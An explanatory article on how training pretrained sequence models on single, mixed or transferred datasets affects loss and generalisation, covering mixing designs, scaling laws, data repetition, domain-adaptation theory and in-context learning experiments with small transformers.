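# Mixed-dataset training and generalisation in pretrained sequence models

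## The three kinds of training being compared

A sequence model is a program that takes the beginning of a sequence and predicts what comes next. The sequence may be text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), a series of electricity readings, or the successive movements of a robot arm. Most current sequence models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. A pretrained model has already been trained at length on a large body of data before anyone adapts it to a particular job. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known examples.

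Someone building a pretrained sequence model can train it on a single source, on several at once, or on whatever data is plentiful, hoping that the training carries over to the source they care about. This choice determines, for instance, whether Swahili gets its own model or a small share in a model of a hundred languages. Comparing the options also provides evidence on the more theoretical question of why a model with broad training can do well on a source it never saw. Researchers dispute whether such a model has learned something general or its training data contained something close to the test.

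### Prediction, loss and domains

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the training procedure for text. At each position, the model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the book's example, after "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true next token, so it is 0.82 if that token is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The text doesn't need to be labelled because it already contains the correct next tokens.

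The loss on a dataset is the average of these penalties, and lower is better. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a rise of 0.02 in loss increases perplexity by about 2%. No model reaches zero loss on real text, because real text is partly unpredictable.

A domain is a body of data from one source or of one kind, such as code or Swahili text. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, represent a mixture of domains as a list of weights that add up to 1. Each weight, or mixing ratio, is the share of training data that comes from that domain. Domains overlap, so "language only" is usually an approximation. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, point out that source code is full of English comments and that web text still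 contains some code after cleaning.

Test data is in-distribution if it consists of unseen examples from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another source. The same Swahili test set can therefore be in-distribution for one model and OOD for another.

A pretrained model can still adapt to a new domain. Fine-tuning continues training on data from that domain and changes the model's parameters. In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged, but the model's predictions improve when the user puts a few worked examples in the input. Both methods use data from the target domain, so good results after fine-tuning are weaker evidence of transfer than good results with no target data.

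### A table for reading the results

Single-dataset training trains a model on one domain, which produces a specialist. Mixed training trains one model on several domains. Cross-dataset transfer means training a model on some domains and testing it on another that was left out of training. A small table with invented losses can show all three.

| Training data | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C (never in training) |
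|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 2.37 | 3.40 | 3.60 |
| B only | 3.10 | 2.20 | 3.50 |
| A + B | 2.39 | 2.23 | 3.20 |

The in-domain penalty of mixing is how much worse the mixed model performs than a specialist on the dataset the specialist was trained on. Here it is 0.02 on A and 0.03 on B. In real experiments this number can be negative, which means the mixed model did better than the specialist even on that dataset.

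The gain over transfer from elsewhere is the difference between the results of the mixed model and those of a model that was not trained on the target. On A, this is 3.10 minus 2.39, or 0.71. This is the relevant figure for someone who cares about A and would otherwise have to use a model trained on B.

The gain on the unseen domain, C, is calculated from the last column. The mixture gains 0.30 over the better of the two specialists and 0.40 over the worse one. Authors can use either comparison, but the second makes the mixture look better, so it is worth checking which one they used.

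All of these subtractions are between entries in the same column. Subtracting between entries in the same row is much less reliable, because some domains are harder to predict than others and because loss per token depends on how the text is split into tokens. For *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained over 10,000 small models on some 250 languages. They dealt with the tokenization problem by fixing one tokenizer (the routine that splits text into tokens) for each target language and using it for every model they tested on that language.

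*PreDiff-LM* (2026) provides a real example of one row of the table, from a model trained only on Wikipedia articles. (The model fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one, but the logic of the table is the same.) Its perplexity was 28.7 on Wikipedia, 62.8 on news and 142.5 on code. Some of the high perplexity on code surely comes from how different code is from the training data, but we can't tell how much without testing a second model, trained on data that includes code, on the same code.

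Papers that report more of these comparisons tend to have mixed results. Lee, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Your Fact Verifier*, trained classifiers on fact-checking and hate-speech datasets, alone and in combination, and scored them by F1, an accuracy measure where higher is better. Adding a fact-checking dataset, Mocheg, to a hate-speech dataset, HateXplain, improved the score on HateXplain by 13.65%. The same mixture also beat HateXplain alone by 9.97% on Toxigen, a hate-speech dataset not used in training either classifier. But on PubHealth, a dataset of health claims, no mixture beat training on PubHealth alone. The largest dataset, with over a million examples, transferred poorly when used by itself. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences deserve little weight, but the large ones are enough to show that mixing neither always helps nor always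 hurts.

### What the experimenter holds fixed

The invented table leaves out how much data each model got, which matters a great deal. Suppose a developer has been training on 100 billion tokens of A and now wants half of the training data to be B. The developer could keep the total at 100 billion by replacing 50 billion tokens of A with B, or keep all of A and add 100 billion tokens of B, which would double both the total and the computing bill. The reported mixing ratio would be 50% in either case.

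Petty and colleagues call the first design competitive and the second additive. Plainer names are fixed-total and fixed-target. If *m* is the share of added data, the fixed-target design needs a total equal to the target tokens divided by (1 − *m*), which grows without limit as *m* approaches 1. Petty and colleagues see merits in both designs. Fixing the total gives a fair comparison for a given amount of compute, but at 90% code it removes nearly all the English data, which developers who want better code seldom do. Fixing the target avoids that problem but no longer holds compute constant. They therefore also trained models on language alone, each matched to the total token count of one of the mixtures.

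To see how much the choice matters, one needs a way to turn token counts into losses. The standard tool is a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used over 400 language models of 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters to fit

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. Both shrink as N and D grow, more and more slowly. (The A and B in the formula are fitted constants and have nothing to do with domains A and B.)

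The original constants were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the trouble to an optimiser that had stopped too early and to figures that the paper had rounded too coarsely. Their own fit, to 240 runs that they reconstructed from a published graph, is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The formula is less exact than it looks, because the 2085 has a standard error of 1293. Fitting five constants at once is difficult. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual method, which starts the search from a grid of 4,500 combinations of initial values and keeps the best result. The formula is still good enough for an illustration.

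For a model with a billion parameters, the first two terms add up to 2.174 regardless of the data. At 100 billion tokens, the data term adds 0.197, for a loss of 2.372. Calculating the loss on A for a mixture also requires an exchange rate, which is the number of tokens of A that one token of B is worth for predicting A. If that rate is a half, and learning B uses none of the model capacity needed for A, then 50 billion tokens of each are worth 75 billion tokens of A, and 100 billion of each are worth 150 billion. The second-to-last column gives compute, based on the approximation Hoffmann and colleagues use, 6ND arithmetic operations.

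| Design | Tokens of A (billions) | Tokens of B (billions) | Compute (operations) | Predicted loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 100 | 0 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.372 |
| Fixed total | 50 | 50 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.394 |
| Fixed target | 100 | 100 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.345 |
| A only, with double the data | 200 | 0 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.328 |

Mixing in B raises the loss on A by 0.022 when the total amount of training is fixed, but lowers it by 0.027 when the amount of training on A is fixed. Researchers could therefore correctly report that B hurts or that it helps, depending on which amount they hold fixed.

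Under a fixed total, each token of B displaces a token of A, so it lowers the loss on A only if it is worth more than the token it displaced. The exchange rate therefore has to exceed one. Under a fixed target, B displaces no A, so the rate only has to exceed zero. The two comparisons give opposite answers when the rate is between zero and one, which is probably the case for most related domains.

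The last row of the table shows that if the developer had spent the doubled budget on more A, the loss would have been 2.328, which is better than the mixture's. The mixture does reduce the loss by 0.027 in the fixed-target comparison, but only relative to a model trained with half the compute. Another 100 billion tokens of A may not exist, though, and in that case B may be the best data available.

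A token of B is plausibly worth half a token of A only when B is added to plenty of A, and B is worth much less by itself. The B-only model in the first table had a loss of 3.10 on A, the loss the formula gives for about 1.5 billion tokens of A, even though it had trained on far more tokens of B.

The reversal also appears in real experiments. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested both designs on models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters, using text in 30 languages and increasing the share of English. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, the average loss on the other languages stayed roughly level until English reached about 40%, then got worse. When they fixed the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, the loss on the other languages barely changed, even at 60% English.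 At that share, the first design has 40 billion non-English tokens and the second has 90 billion.

A rise in loss therefore means different things in the two designs. When the total amount of data is fixed, the rise may only reflect the missing target data. When the amount of target data is fixed, none is missing, so a rise points to interference, where data from one domain makes the model worse at another. Chang and colleagues found such interference. They expressed each model's loss as the amount of target-language text that would have produced the same loss in a model trained on that language alone. Adding a billion tokens of similar languages was equivalent to having 22% more text for a language with a million tokens, but to losing 63% of the text for a language with a billion. Their models had at most 45 million parameters, and they think the interference probably occurred because models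 that small ran out of capacity.

### Repeated data

There is one more quantity to pin down. A model can train on ten billion tokens of Swahili by reading ten billion different tokens, or by reading one billion of them ten times. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, keep the two apart with a simple formula:

r = h · D_total / D_target

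where h is the mixing ratio of the target domain, D_total the number of training tokens, D_target the number of *unique* target tokens and r the number of times the model goes through them. With a billion unique tokens, a ratio of 10% and a total of 100 billion, r is 10. The common rule of thumb for training on a single source is to stay below about four passes. In over 2,000 runs, Sedova and colleagues found that a scarce source inside a mixture could take far more, with the best number of passes reaching 15 to 20.

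A mixing ratio alone gives little information about what a model has seen, because a small dataset may be repeated many times. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) mixes a little specialist data into general pretraining, and a ratio of only 5% meant about 33 passes through that data. How useful repeated text is compared with fresh text depends on the domain. In the fixed-budget experiments of *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), the loss on code, medical text and Wikipedia rose noticeably as repeated tokens replaced new ones.

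The basic scaling law has no place for any of this, since it knows only the size of the model and the number of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) adds the mixing ratios and fits a separate formula for each target domain. Sedova and colleagues add repetition as well. In their version, r passes through the target data count as

D_target · (1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

tokens, where r₁ is a constant to be fitted. The first few passes count almost in full. Later ones count for less and less, and the total never exceeds (1 + r₁) times the unique data. The general data in the mixture never repeats and so goes on counting in full, which is how the formula accounts for the extra passes that a scarce source can take when it has company.

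## What theory predicts when datasets are combined

A scaling law can fit a set of training runs well without explaining why data from one domain helps or hurts performance on another. Theoretical work instead derives the effects of mixing from assumptions about the data and the learner. The assumed learner is far simpler than a real language model, but the results explain several patterns that look odd at first, such as a dataset that helps in small amounts and hurts in large ones.

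### A limit on the error in a new domain

The usual starting point is a theorem that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It concerns classifiers that answer yes or no, such as spam filters. Suppose a developer has plenty of labelled examples from a source domain, S, and wants to use the resulting classifier on a target domain, T. For every classifier *f* that the learner could have chosen,

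error_T(f) ≤ error_S(f) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Error here is the share of wrong answers. (The full theorem adds a small term for estimating the distance from a finite sample.)

The distance d(S, T) depends on the learner as well as the data. For each pair of available classifiers, the rate at which they disagree may differ between S and T, and the distance is twice the largest such difference. Domains can therefore look very different and still count as close, provided the differences don't affect how often classifiers disagree. The remaining quantity, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single available classifier achieves.

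The proof compares f with the best joint classifier, f*. On the target, f can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most the error of f* plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher on the target than on the source. On the source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at a rate no higher than the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

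Unlabelled data is enough to estimate the distance, for instance by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart and measuring how often it fails. Estimating λ requires labelled examples from both domains. For example, if reviewers use "unpredictable" to praise a plot but to criticise a car's steering, a classifier that counts words will struggle to do well on both, and only the labels will show that the word's sentiment differs.

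Often a developer has some target data too, and must decide how much to rely on it. Ben-David and colleagues give the target error a weight of α in training and the source error a weight of 1 − α. With n_T target examples and n_S source examples, a simplified version of their bound on the extra error, compared with the best classifier available for the target, is

√( V · (α²/n_T + (1 − α)²/n_S) ) + (1 − α) · G

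V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is, and G combines the distance with λ. The square-root term is the error from having a limited sample, and it is lowest when every example counts equally. The term (1 − α) · G is the error from learning from the wrong domain.

With target data alone, the expression is √(V/n_T). Shifting some weight to the source data lowers it only if √(V/n_T) is larger than G, which requires n_T to be below V/G². Ben-David and colleagues use V = 1,601 and G = 0.715, values close to those in their own experiments, and get a threshold of about 3,130 target examples. Beyond that, the best weight for the source data is zero, however much of it there is.

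Below the threshold, source data helps, but the benefit shrinks quickly as target examples are added. With 1,000 target examples and 10,000 source examples, the best α is 0.27, and the expression falls from 1.27 to 0.97. With 2,500 target examples and the same source data, the best α is 0.73, and the expression falls only from 0.80 to 0.79.

These numbers are nearly worthless as guarantees, since no error rate can exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues therefore tested only whether the bound has the same shape as the measured error. They trained linear classifiers to label Amazon clothing reviews as positive or negative, using additional reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. Source domains that were easier to tell apart from clothing led to higher error. The best α rose with the number of clothing reviews, as the formula predicts, and the α that minimised the bound also gave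 a low error in practice.

The theorem also extends to several sources, and this version gives the theory's clearest argument for mixed training. The bound depends on the distance between the target and the mixture as a whole. A target that is half news and half forum posts may be far from either source but very close to an even mixture of them. Training on the mixture then has a much better bound than training on either source alone, as long as some single classifier does well on both the mixture and the target.

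### When a little foreign data helps and more does harm

An upper bound limits the error, but the actual error can change quite differently from the bound. In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) constructed an example simple enough that the error itself can be calculated. Each input is a single number. In the target domain, one class has values centred on −5 and the other on +5, both with a standard deviation of 10, so the classes overlap heavily. The foreign domain is the same except that all values are 1.6 higher. The learner estimates the average of each class and sets its threshold halfway between the two averages, without knowing which examples are foreign.

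The ideal dividing line for the target is at zero. With 100 target examples, the learner's line differs from this ideal by a random error with variance 1. Adding non-target examples reduces the variance but shifts the line towards 1.6.

| Foreign examples added | Variance of the line | Squared bias | Sum | Error rate on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.3094 |
| 28 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.3093 |
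| 200 | 0.33 | 1.14 | 1.47 | 0.3098 |

The differences in the last column are tiny because even a perfect dividing line would have an error rate of 0.3085. But the 28 foreign examples eliminate about a tenth of the error that better training could remove, and the 200 increase that error by almost half.

Adding foreign examples at first reduces the variance faster than it raises the squared bias, but later the squared bias rises faster. If the shift were below about 0.7 instead of 1.6, the squared bias would never rise faster than the variance falls, so every foreign example would help. A larger target sample would leave less variance for foreign examples to remove. This is a fixed-target design, so the harm is interference.

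Ben-David and colleagues' bound doesn't capture any of this. When De Silva and colleagues applied it to their example, the bound was above 2.3, several times the true error, and didn't dip where the true error did. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn also used an exact calculation instead of a bound, for ridge regression, a standard linear method. They found that when the relation between inputs and labels changes at test time, the error could fall and then rise as training data grew in this setting too.

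De Silva and colleagues then looked for the same dip in neural networks that classify images. In one experiment, the target task was to tell birds from cats using 100 images, and the foreign images showed the same animals rotated by a fixed angle. Slightly rotated images lowered the error no matter how many they added. With rotations of 60 or 135 degrees, the error fell and then rose, and adding 20 foreign images per target image gave a higher error than adding a smaller number. They found similar curves when they used blurred images and when they added sketches to a set of 30 photographs of dogs, elephants and horses.

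For a network that classified CIFAR-10 images, adding images from another dataset, ImageNet, kept lowering the error, though more slowly than adding more CIFAR-10 images did. The dip also shrank or vanished in experiments with more target data, as the calculation predicts.

De Silva and colleagues removed the harm by weighting the examples. They tried a range of values for α, the weight on the target loss, and with the best value the error no longer rose as foreign data accumulated. In their CIFAR-10 tasks the best α was close to 1 but never exactly 1, so the foreign data was still slightly useful. Weighting could have failed, because a large network can fit every training example, and the weights make no difference if the loss on both groups is zero. In practice the loss gets close to zero without reaching it, which may be why the weights still mattered.

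The remedy requires knowing which examples are foreign and having spare target data for choosing α. When the foreign examples were not identified, neither data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) nor prior training on 14,000 other bird and cat images stopped the error from rising. Someone who deliberately mixes known domains can meet the first requirement, because they know the source of every example.

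### Skills that share a limited capacity

The learner in De Silva and colleagues' calculation only has to place one dividing line, so the example can't show how the effects of mixing depend on model size. The most useful theory for that comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, in which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that what a model can learn from text consists of separate units of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A model either has a given skill or lacks it. Some skills are needed often and most rarely, with the *k*-th most common needed at a rate proportional to k^(−s), where s is greater than 1.

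If a model has room for N skills, it learns the N most common ones. Whenever a prediction requires one of the others, the loss is higher by a fixed amount. Summing the frequencies of the missing skills gives a loss proportional to N^(−(s−1)), on top of the loss that no model can avoid. A power law in skill frequency thus produces a power law in model size, which is the form that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted.

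The evidence for this picture is suggestive. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. They also automatically sorted the behaviour of real language models into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow a power law with the right exponent. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), their model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training.

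Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, extend the idea to several domains. They assume that all domains need the same H common skills, such as basic grammar and arithmetic, and that the rarer skills of each domain are of no use anywhere else. Let x_i be the number of skills that the model has learned among those relevant to domain *i*, counting the shared ones. Since the model has to store the shared skills only once, its capacity N limits the total as follows:

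Σ (x_i − H) ≤ N − H, with every x_i at least H

Within that limit, training is assumed to minimise the average loss Σ h_i · c_i · x_i^(−b_i), where h_i is the mixing ratio of domain *i*, and c_i and b_i are constants that describe how its loss falls. So capacity goes wherever it reduces the training loss most. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) uses much the same hypothesis.

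Suppose the capacity is 100 skills, the loss on a domain is 1/x, and each domain in the mixture has the same share.

| Training data | Skills covered per domain | Loss on each domain |
|---|---|---|
| One domain | 100 | 0.0100 |
| Two domains with no skills in common | 50 | 0.0200 |
| Two domains with 60 skills in common | 80 | 0.0125 |

In the last row, each domain has the 60 shared skills and 20 of its own. Together they use 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 units, exactly the capacity. Mixing raises the loss in each domain by 0.0025 when the domains overlap and by 0.01 when they don't. A specialist in one of the overlapping domains would have a loss of 1/60, or 0.0167, on the other, which is 0.0042 higher than the mixed model's loss.

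Changing the mixing ratio can have a large effect. If one of the two overlapping domains makes up 80% of the data, the best allocation gives it all 40 remaining units. The loss on the larger domain is then 0.01, the same as a specialist's. For the smaller domain, the model learns only the shared skills and has a loss of 0.0167, even though that domain makes up a fifth of the training data.

The penalty for mixing is smaller in absolute terms in a bigger model. With a capacity of 1,000 and the same 60 shared skills, the specialist's loss is 0.0010 and the mixed model's is 0.0019, a difference of 0.0009. But the ratio of the mixed model's loss to the specialist's rises towards two, because the shared skills become a negligible fraction of the skills the model has learned. That ratio would be hard to see in real text, where most of the remaining loss is unavoidable. The example supports the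 suspicion of Chang and colleagues that their small multilingual models suffered from interference because they had run out of capacity.

Real domains surely share some rare skills too. Dai and Zheng argue that this matters little for predicting the effect of changing the mixing ratio. If two domains both use a skill, its overall frequency stays fairly stable when one domain's share rises and the other's falls, so the model tends to have the skill at both ratios or lack it at both. In simulations, the prediction error stayed low when up to 40% of the rare skills were shared. The argument doesn't cover whether adding a domain helps at all, which can depend a great deal on how many rare skills it shares with the others.

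### Noise from limited data

In practice, the best training mixture for a given test often has considerably different proportions from the test itself. Capacity alone doesn't explain this. If training always divided capacity in the best way for the training mixture, the best mixture would have the same proportions as the test.

Dai and Zheng therefore add a second factor, noise. They derive it from a linear regression model that sees each example once. Patterns of variation in the data take the place of skills, and the strength of a pattern takes the place of a skill's frequency. The model still divides its capacity as before, but it also learns each pattern imperfectly, and the fewer examples it has seen, the larger the error. The loss on domain *i* becomes

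L_i = c_i · x_i^(−b_i) + A_i · (D · h_i)^(−a_i) + E_i

where D is the total number of training tokens, so that D · h_i is the number from domain *i*. E_i is the unavoidable loss, and A_i and a_i describe how noisy the domain is and how quickly the noise fades. The noise term depends on a domain's own data alone. It shifts the best mixture towards domains that are harder to learn, because extra examples reduce the loss more there.

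The amount of data can limit both how many skills a model learns and how well it learns them. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a formula in which model size and unique data jointly determine how many skills a model acquires. Repeating text doesn't add examples of rare skills missing from it, so a larger model gains less when unique data is scarce.

Dai and Zheng tested their formula on an existing set of 64 models with a billion parameters each, all trained on 25 billion tokens but in different mixtures of 17 domains. They fitted the constants on some of the mixtures and predicted the losses on the rest. The average error was 1.53%, compared with 2.21% for the best of the earlier formulas, which they call the additive law. Their formula has 85 constants, 5 per domain, while the additive law has 595. The version of their formula with capacity but no noise had an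 error of 2.06% with 51 constants.

This is better evidence for the formula than for the mechanism behind it. One of the older formulas, in which the loss on a domain depends only on that domain's own share, had an error of just 2.96%, so a formula can fit decently without including competition for capacity.

The theory did well at extrapolation, which is a harder test. Dai and Zheng fitted the constants on models with 200 million parameters, trained on 8 billion tokens from four domains, and calculated the best mixture for 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens. The larger model reached a lower loss with that mixture than with either the one calculated for the small scale or the one chosen by the additive law. In a test with seven domains, they extrapolated from 122 million parameters to a billion. Their mixture matched the final loss of the additive law's mixture, even though that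 law was fitted to runs at many sizes, including the target size.

### Why training proportions can differ from test proportions

Noise can make it worthwhile to train on different domain proportions from those in the test data, even when every domain is equally hard and training on one doesn't help with another. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Shift is Good* with an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. A student has 100 hours to study, and the error rate on each topic is one divided by the hours spent on it. Studying in the proportions of the exam gives an error of 0.9/90 + 0.1/10, or 2.0%. Spending 75 hours on European history and 25 on Chinese history gives 0.9/75 + 0.1/25, or 1.6%.

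The reason is diminishing returns. After 90 hours of European history and 10 of Chinese history, another hour of Chinese history lowers the exam error about nine times as much as another hour of European history, even though Chinese history counts for much less of the exam. If the error on each topic falls as 1/n^a, where *n* is the amount of study, the best share of study time for a topic is proportional to p^(1/(1+a)), where *p* is its share of the test, so small topics always get a larger share of the study time than of the test. The gain depends on how steeply the error falls. With an exponent of ½ instead of 1, the best split is 81 to 19, and it saves only about 6% of the study time.

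The gain is much greater for memorising facts. If a model learns each fact the first time it appears in training, and the frequencies of facts follow a power law, training in the natural proportions wastes most examples on facts the model has already learned. Under these assumptions, Medvedev and colleagues calculate that with a frequency exponent of 1.5 the error falls as N^(−1/3) under natural proportions and as N^(−1/2) under the best ones, where N is the number of examples. Cutting the error to a tenth would therefore take 1,000 times as much data under natural proportions, but 100 times as much under the best ones.

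They also prove more generally that, with three or more independent domains, some mismatch between training and test proportions beats matching them for almost all test proportions, as long as the error on at least one domain changes with the amount of data. Exceptions include identical domains with equal shares of the test. This doesn't contradict Dai and Zheng's capacity-only model, where matching is always best, because the theorem covers only independent domains, and domains that draw on the same limited capacity aren't independent.

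Medvedev and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer with about 50 million parameters. They invented a large set of skills, each of which turned one digit into another, and had the model apply 10 to 50 of them in a row. A few skills were common and most were rare. Replacing 30% of the training data with exercises on single skills, all equally frequent, let the model reach the same error with 2.2 to 2.6 times fewer tokens. For chains of 10 skills, it needed 1.7 billion tokens instead of 4.1 billion to reach 6.5% error. Some of that gain may have come from training on skills in isolation rather than from seeing rare skills more often.

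### Domains with no training data

All this theory is much less useful for a domain that is missing from the training data. In the capacity example, suppose that a third domain, C, needs the same 60 common skills as the other two. The loss on C is then 1/60 for both the mixed model and a specialist in either of the other domains. Mixing cannot help here because the example assumes that rare skills never carry over. Yet Lee and colleagues found that mixing did help on an unseen hate-speech dataset.

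The noise term can't be used for a domain with a share of zero, because it would give an infinite loss. Dai and Zheng had to exclude such cases when fitting the term, and they list unseen domains as future work. Medvedev and colleagues' calculations likewise assume that the test consists of domains the developer can train on.

Ben-David and colleagues' theorem applies to an unseen target, since a developer can set α to zero and use only source data. But λ is then unknown, and assuming that it is small amounts to assuming that the domains are compatible. The theorem also gives the same bound for any two classifiers with the same source error, but two networks can fit the training data equally well and behave differently on inputs unlike any they trained on. The architecture, the optimiser and the order of the data all affect which network training produces, and the bound includes none of them.

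Finally, these theories treat a trained model as a fixed predictor. With in-context learning, the loss on an unfamiliar domain may fall as the input gets longer, and a theory that assigns one loss to each domain leaves that out.

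## Experiments with small transformers and invented tasks

In-context learning, which those theories leave out, is easiest to study with invented data. Researchers train a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on sequences such as x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), … Each sequence uses a different function f, so the model can predict the next f(x) well only by working out the function from the earlier pairs. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), the template for later experiments, used a weighted sum of 20 inputs as f, with new random weights for each sequence. The trained model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, compared with about 1 for always answering zero.

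Nobody knows exactly what is in the web text that large language models learn from, so it is hard to tell whether a test is out-of-distribution. With invented functions, the experimenter writes the program that produces the training data. A function is outside the training distribution if the program never or almost never produces it. The experimenter can often also calculate the best possible predictions and compare the model's predictions with them. In these experiments, a single function is a task, and a kind of function, such as linear functions, corresponds to a domain.

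### Mixing two kinds of function

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained models with 9.5 million parameters on linear functions of 20 inputs. They trained one model only on dense functions, in which all 20 inputs matter, one only on sparse functions, in which only 2 do, and one on an even mixture. In the main test, they gave each model 16 examples, which is too few to determine the 20 weights of a dense function but enough to work out a sparse one if the model uses the fact that most weights are zero.

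The mixed model, trained on dense and sparse functions in equal proportion, did nearly as well on each kind as the specialist in that kind, and much better than the other specialist. Other mixing ratios gave similar results, as long as neither kind was very rare. Model size did matter. A model with 0.2 million parameters did worse on both kinds, and one with 1.2 million did worse on sparse functions. This is consistent with domains competing for capacity, but in a different mixture, size did not affect the error on one of the two kinds.

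Mixing can also make training much faster. *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) describes a word-selection task on which a model made no real progress for over 180,000 training steps when trained on that task alone. Adding a second version of the task cut the plateau to 3,200 steps. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, derive this kind of speed-up for a simplified transformer trained on two kinds of task, but only when the tasks share some structure. The shared part appears in every training sequence, while each separate part appears in only half of them. The shared part therefore gives a signal twice as strong, and the model learns it first and the rest soon afterwards.

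The results outside the training distribution were much worse. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of straight lines and sine waves, and it predicted both well. When the examples came from the sum of a line and a sine wave, its predictions were erratic unless one of the two dominated the sum. The model could still predict sine waves with fairly rare frequencies, but its predictions broke down as the frequencies fell below 0.01 or rose above 5. The training frequencies averaged 1, and at most about 100 of the billion training sequences had frequencies outside that range.

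In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained separate models on linear functions, quadratic functions, small neural networks with random weights, and a mixture of all three. They then tested the models on new kinds of function, such as cubics and square roots. Given enough examples, each model trained on a single kind of function predicted about as well as fitting that kind of function to the examples would. The model trained on linear functions even showed the spike in error that linear regression is known to have when the number of examples equals the number of inputs.

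On each new kind of function, the mixed model did about as well as the best of the three specialists and better than the other two. It did this by selecting from the kinds of function it had learned rather than producing a new one. Matching the best specialist is still useful, because a developer may not know in advance which specialist that will be.

Some new combinations do work. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that models trained on chains of operations, such as sorting and filtering a list, succeeded on a new chain if it gave the same overall result as a chain in the training data, for instance because the order of two steps made no difference. They failed on new chains with no such equivalent. A line plus a sine wave has no equivalent among lines and sine waves, so on this account the failure is expected.

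### How many tasks a model needs

The program in the experiments above could generate unlimited new functions, but real training data contains a limited number of tasks. So Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) fixed the number of functions in advance in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew M sets of weights for a linear function of 8 inputs and trained only on those M functions, with fresh inputs and noise in each sequence. They then tested on functions outside that set.

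A model can solve the training tasks in two ways. It can memorise the M functions and use the examples to find out which of them is in use. The best predictor of this type averages the stored functions, giving each a weight proportional to

e^(−S/(2σ²))

where S is the function's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in these experiments. A function with a squared error of 2 thus gets about seven times the weight of one with a squared error of 3. Or the model can ignore the list and estimate the weights from the examples alone. The best method for that is ridge regression, which also works for functions that are not on the list. But memorising always gives the lowest average loss on the training tasks, so a model that minimised its training loss perfectly would never generalise.

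With up to about 64 tasks, the models behaved like the memorising predictor and did poorly on new functions. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. To find where the behaviour changed, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed and increased the number of training sequences. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), more training made the model more like the memorising predictor. Above the threshold, it brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

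Because of this task-diversity threshold, more data can make a model worse at new tasks if the data keeps covering the same tasks. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, which is slow given that the space of possible functions grows exponentially. A smaller model had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Weight decay, a common training method that keeps parameters small, also lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

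### How different the tasks have to be

Raventós and colleagues drew their training and test functions from the same distribution, so the new functions were never systematically different from the old ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead left a region of functions out of training. A linear function of 10 inputs has 10 weights, which form an arrow in ten-dimensional space. If all the arrows have length 1, their tips lie on a sphere. Goddard and colleagues trained each model only on functions from a cap of the sphere, meaning all the arrows within some angle of a fixed direction. They trained 12 models, with angles from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15, and tested them on functions from narrow bands all over the sphere, with 50 examples per function.

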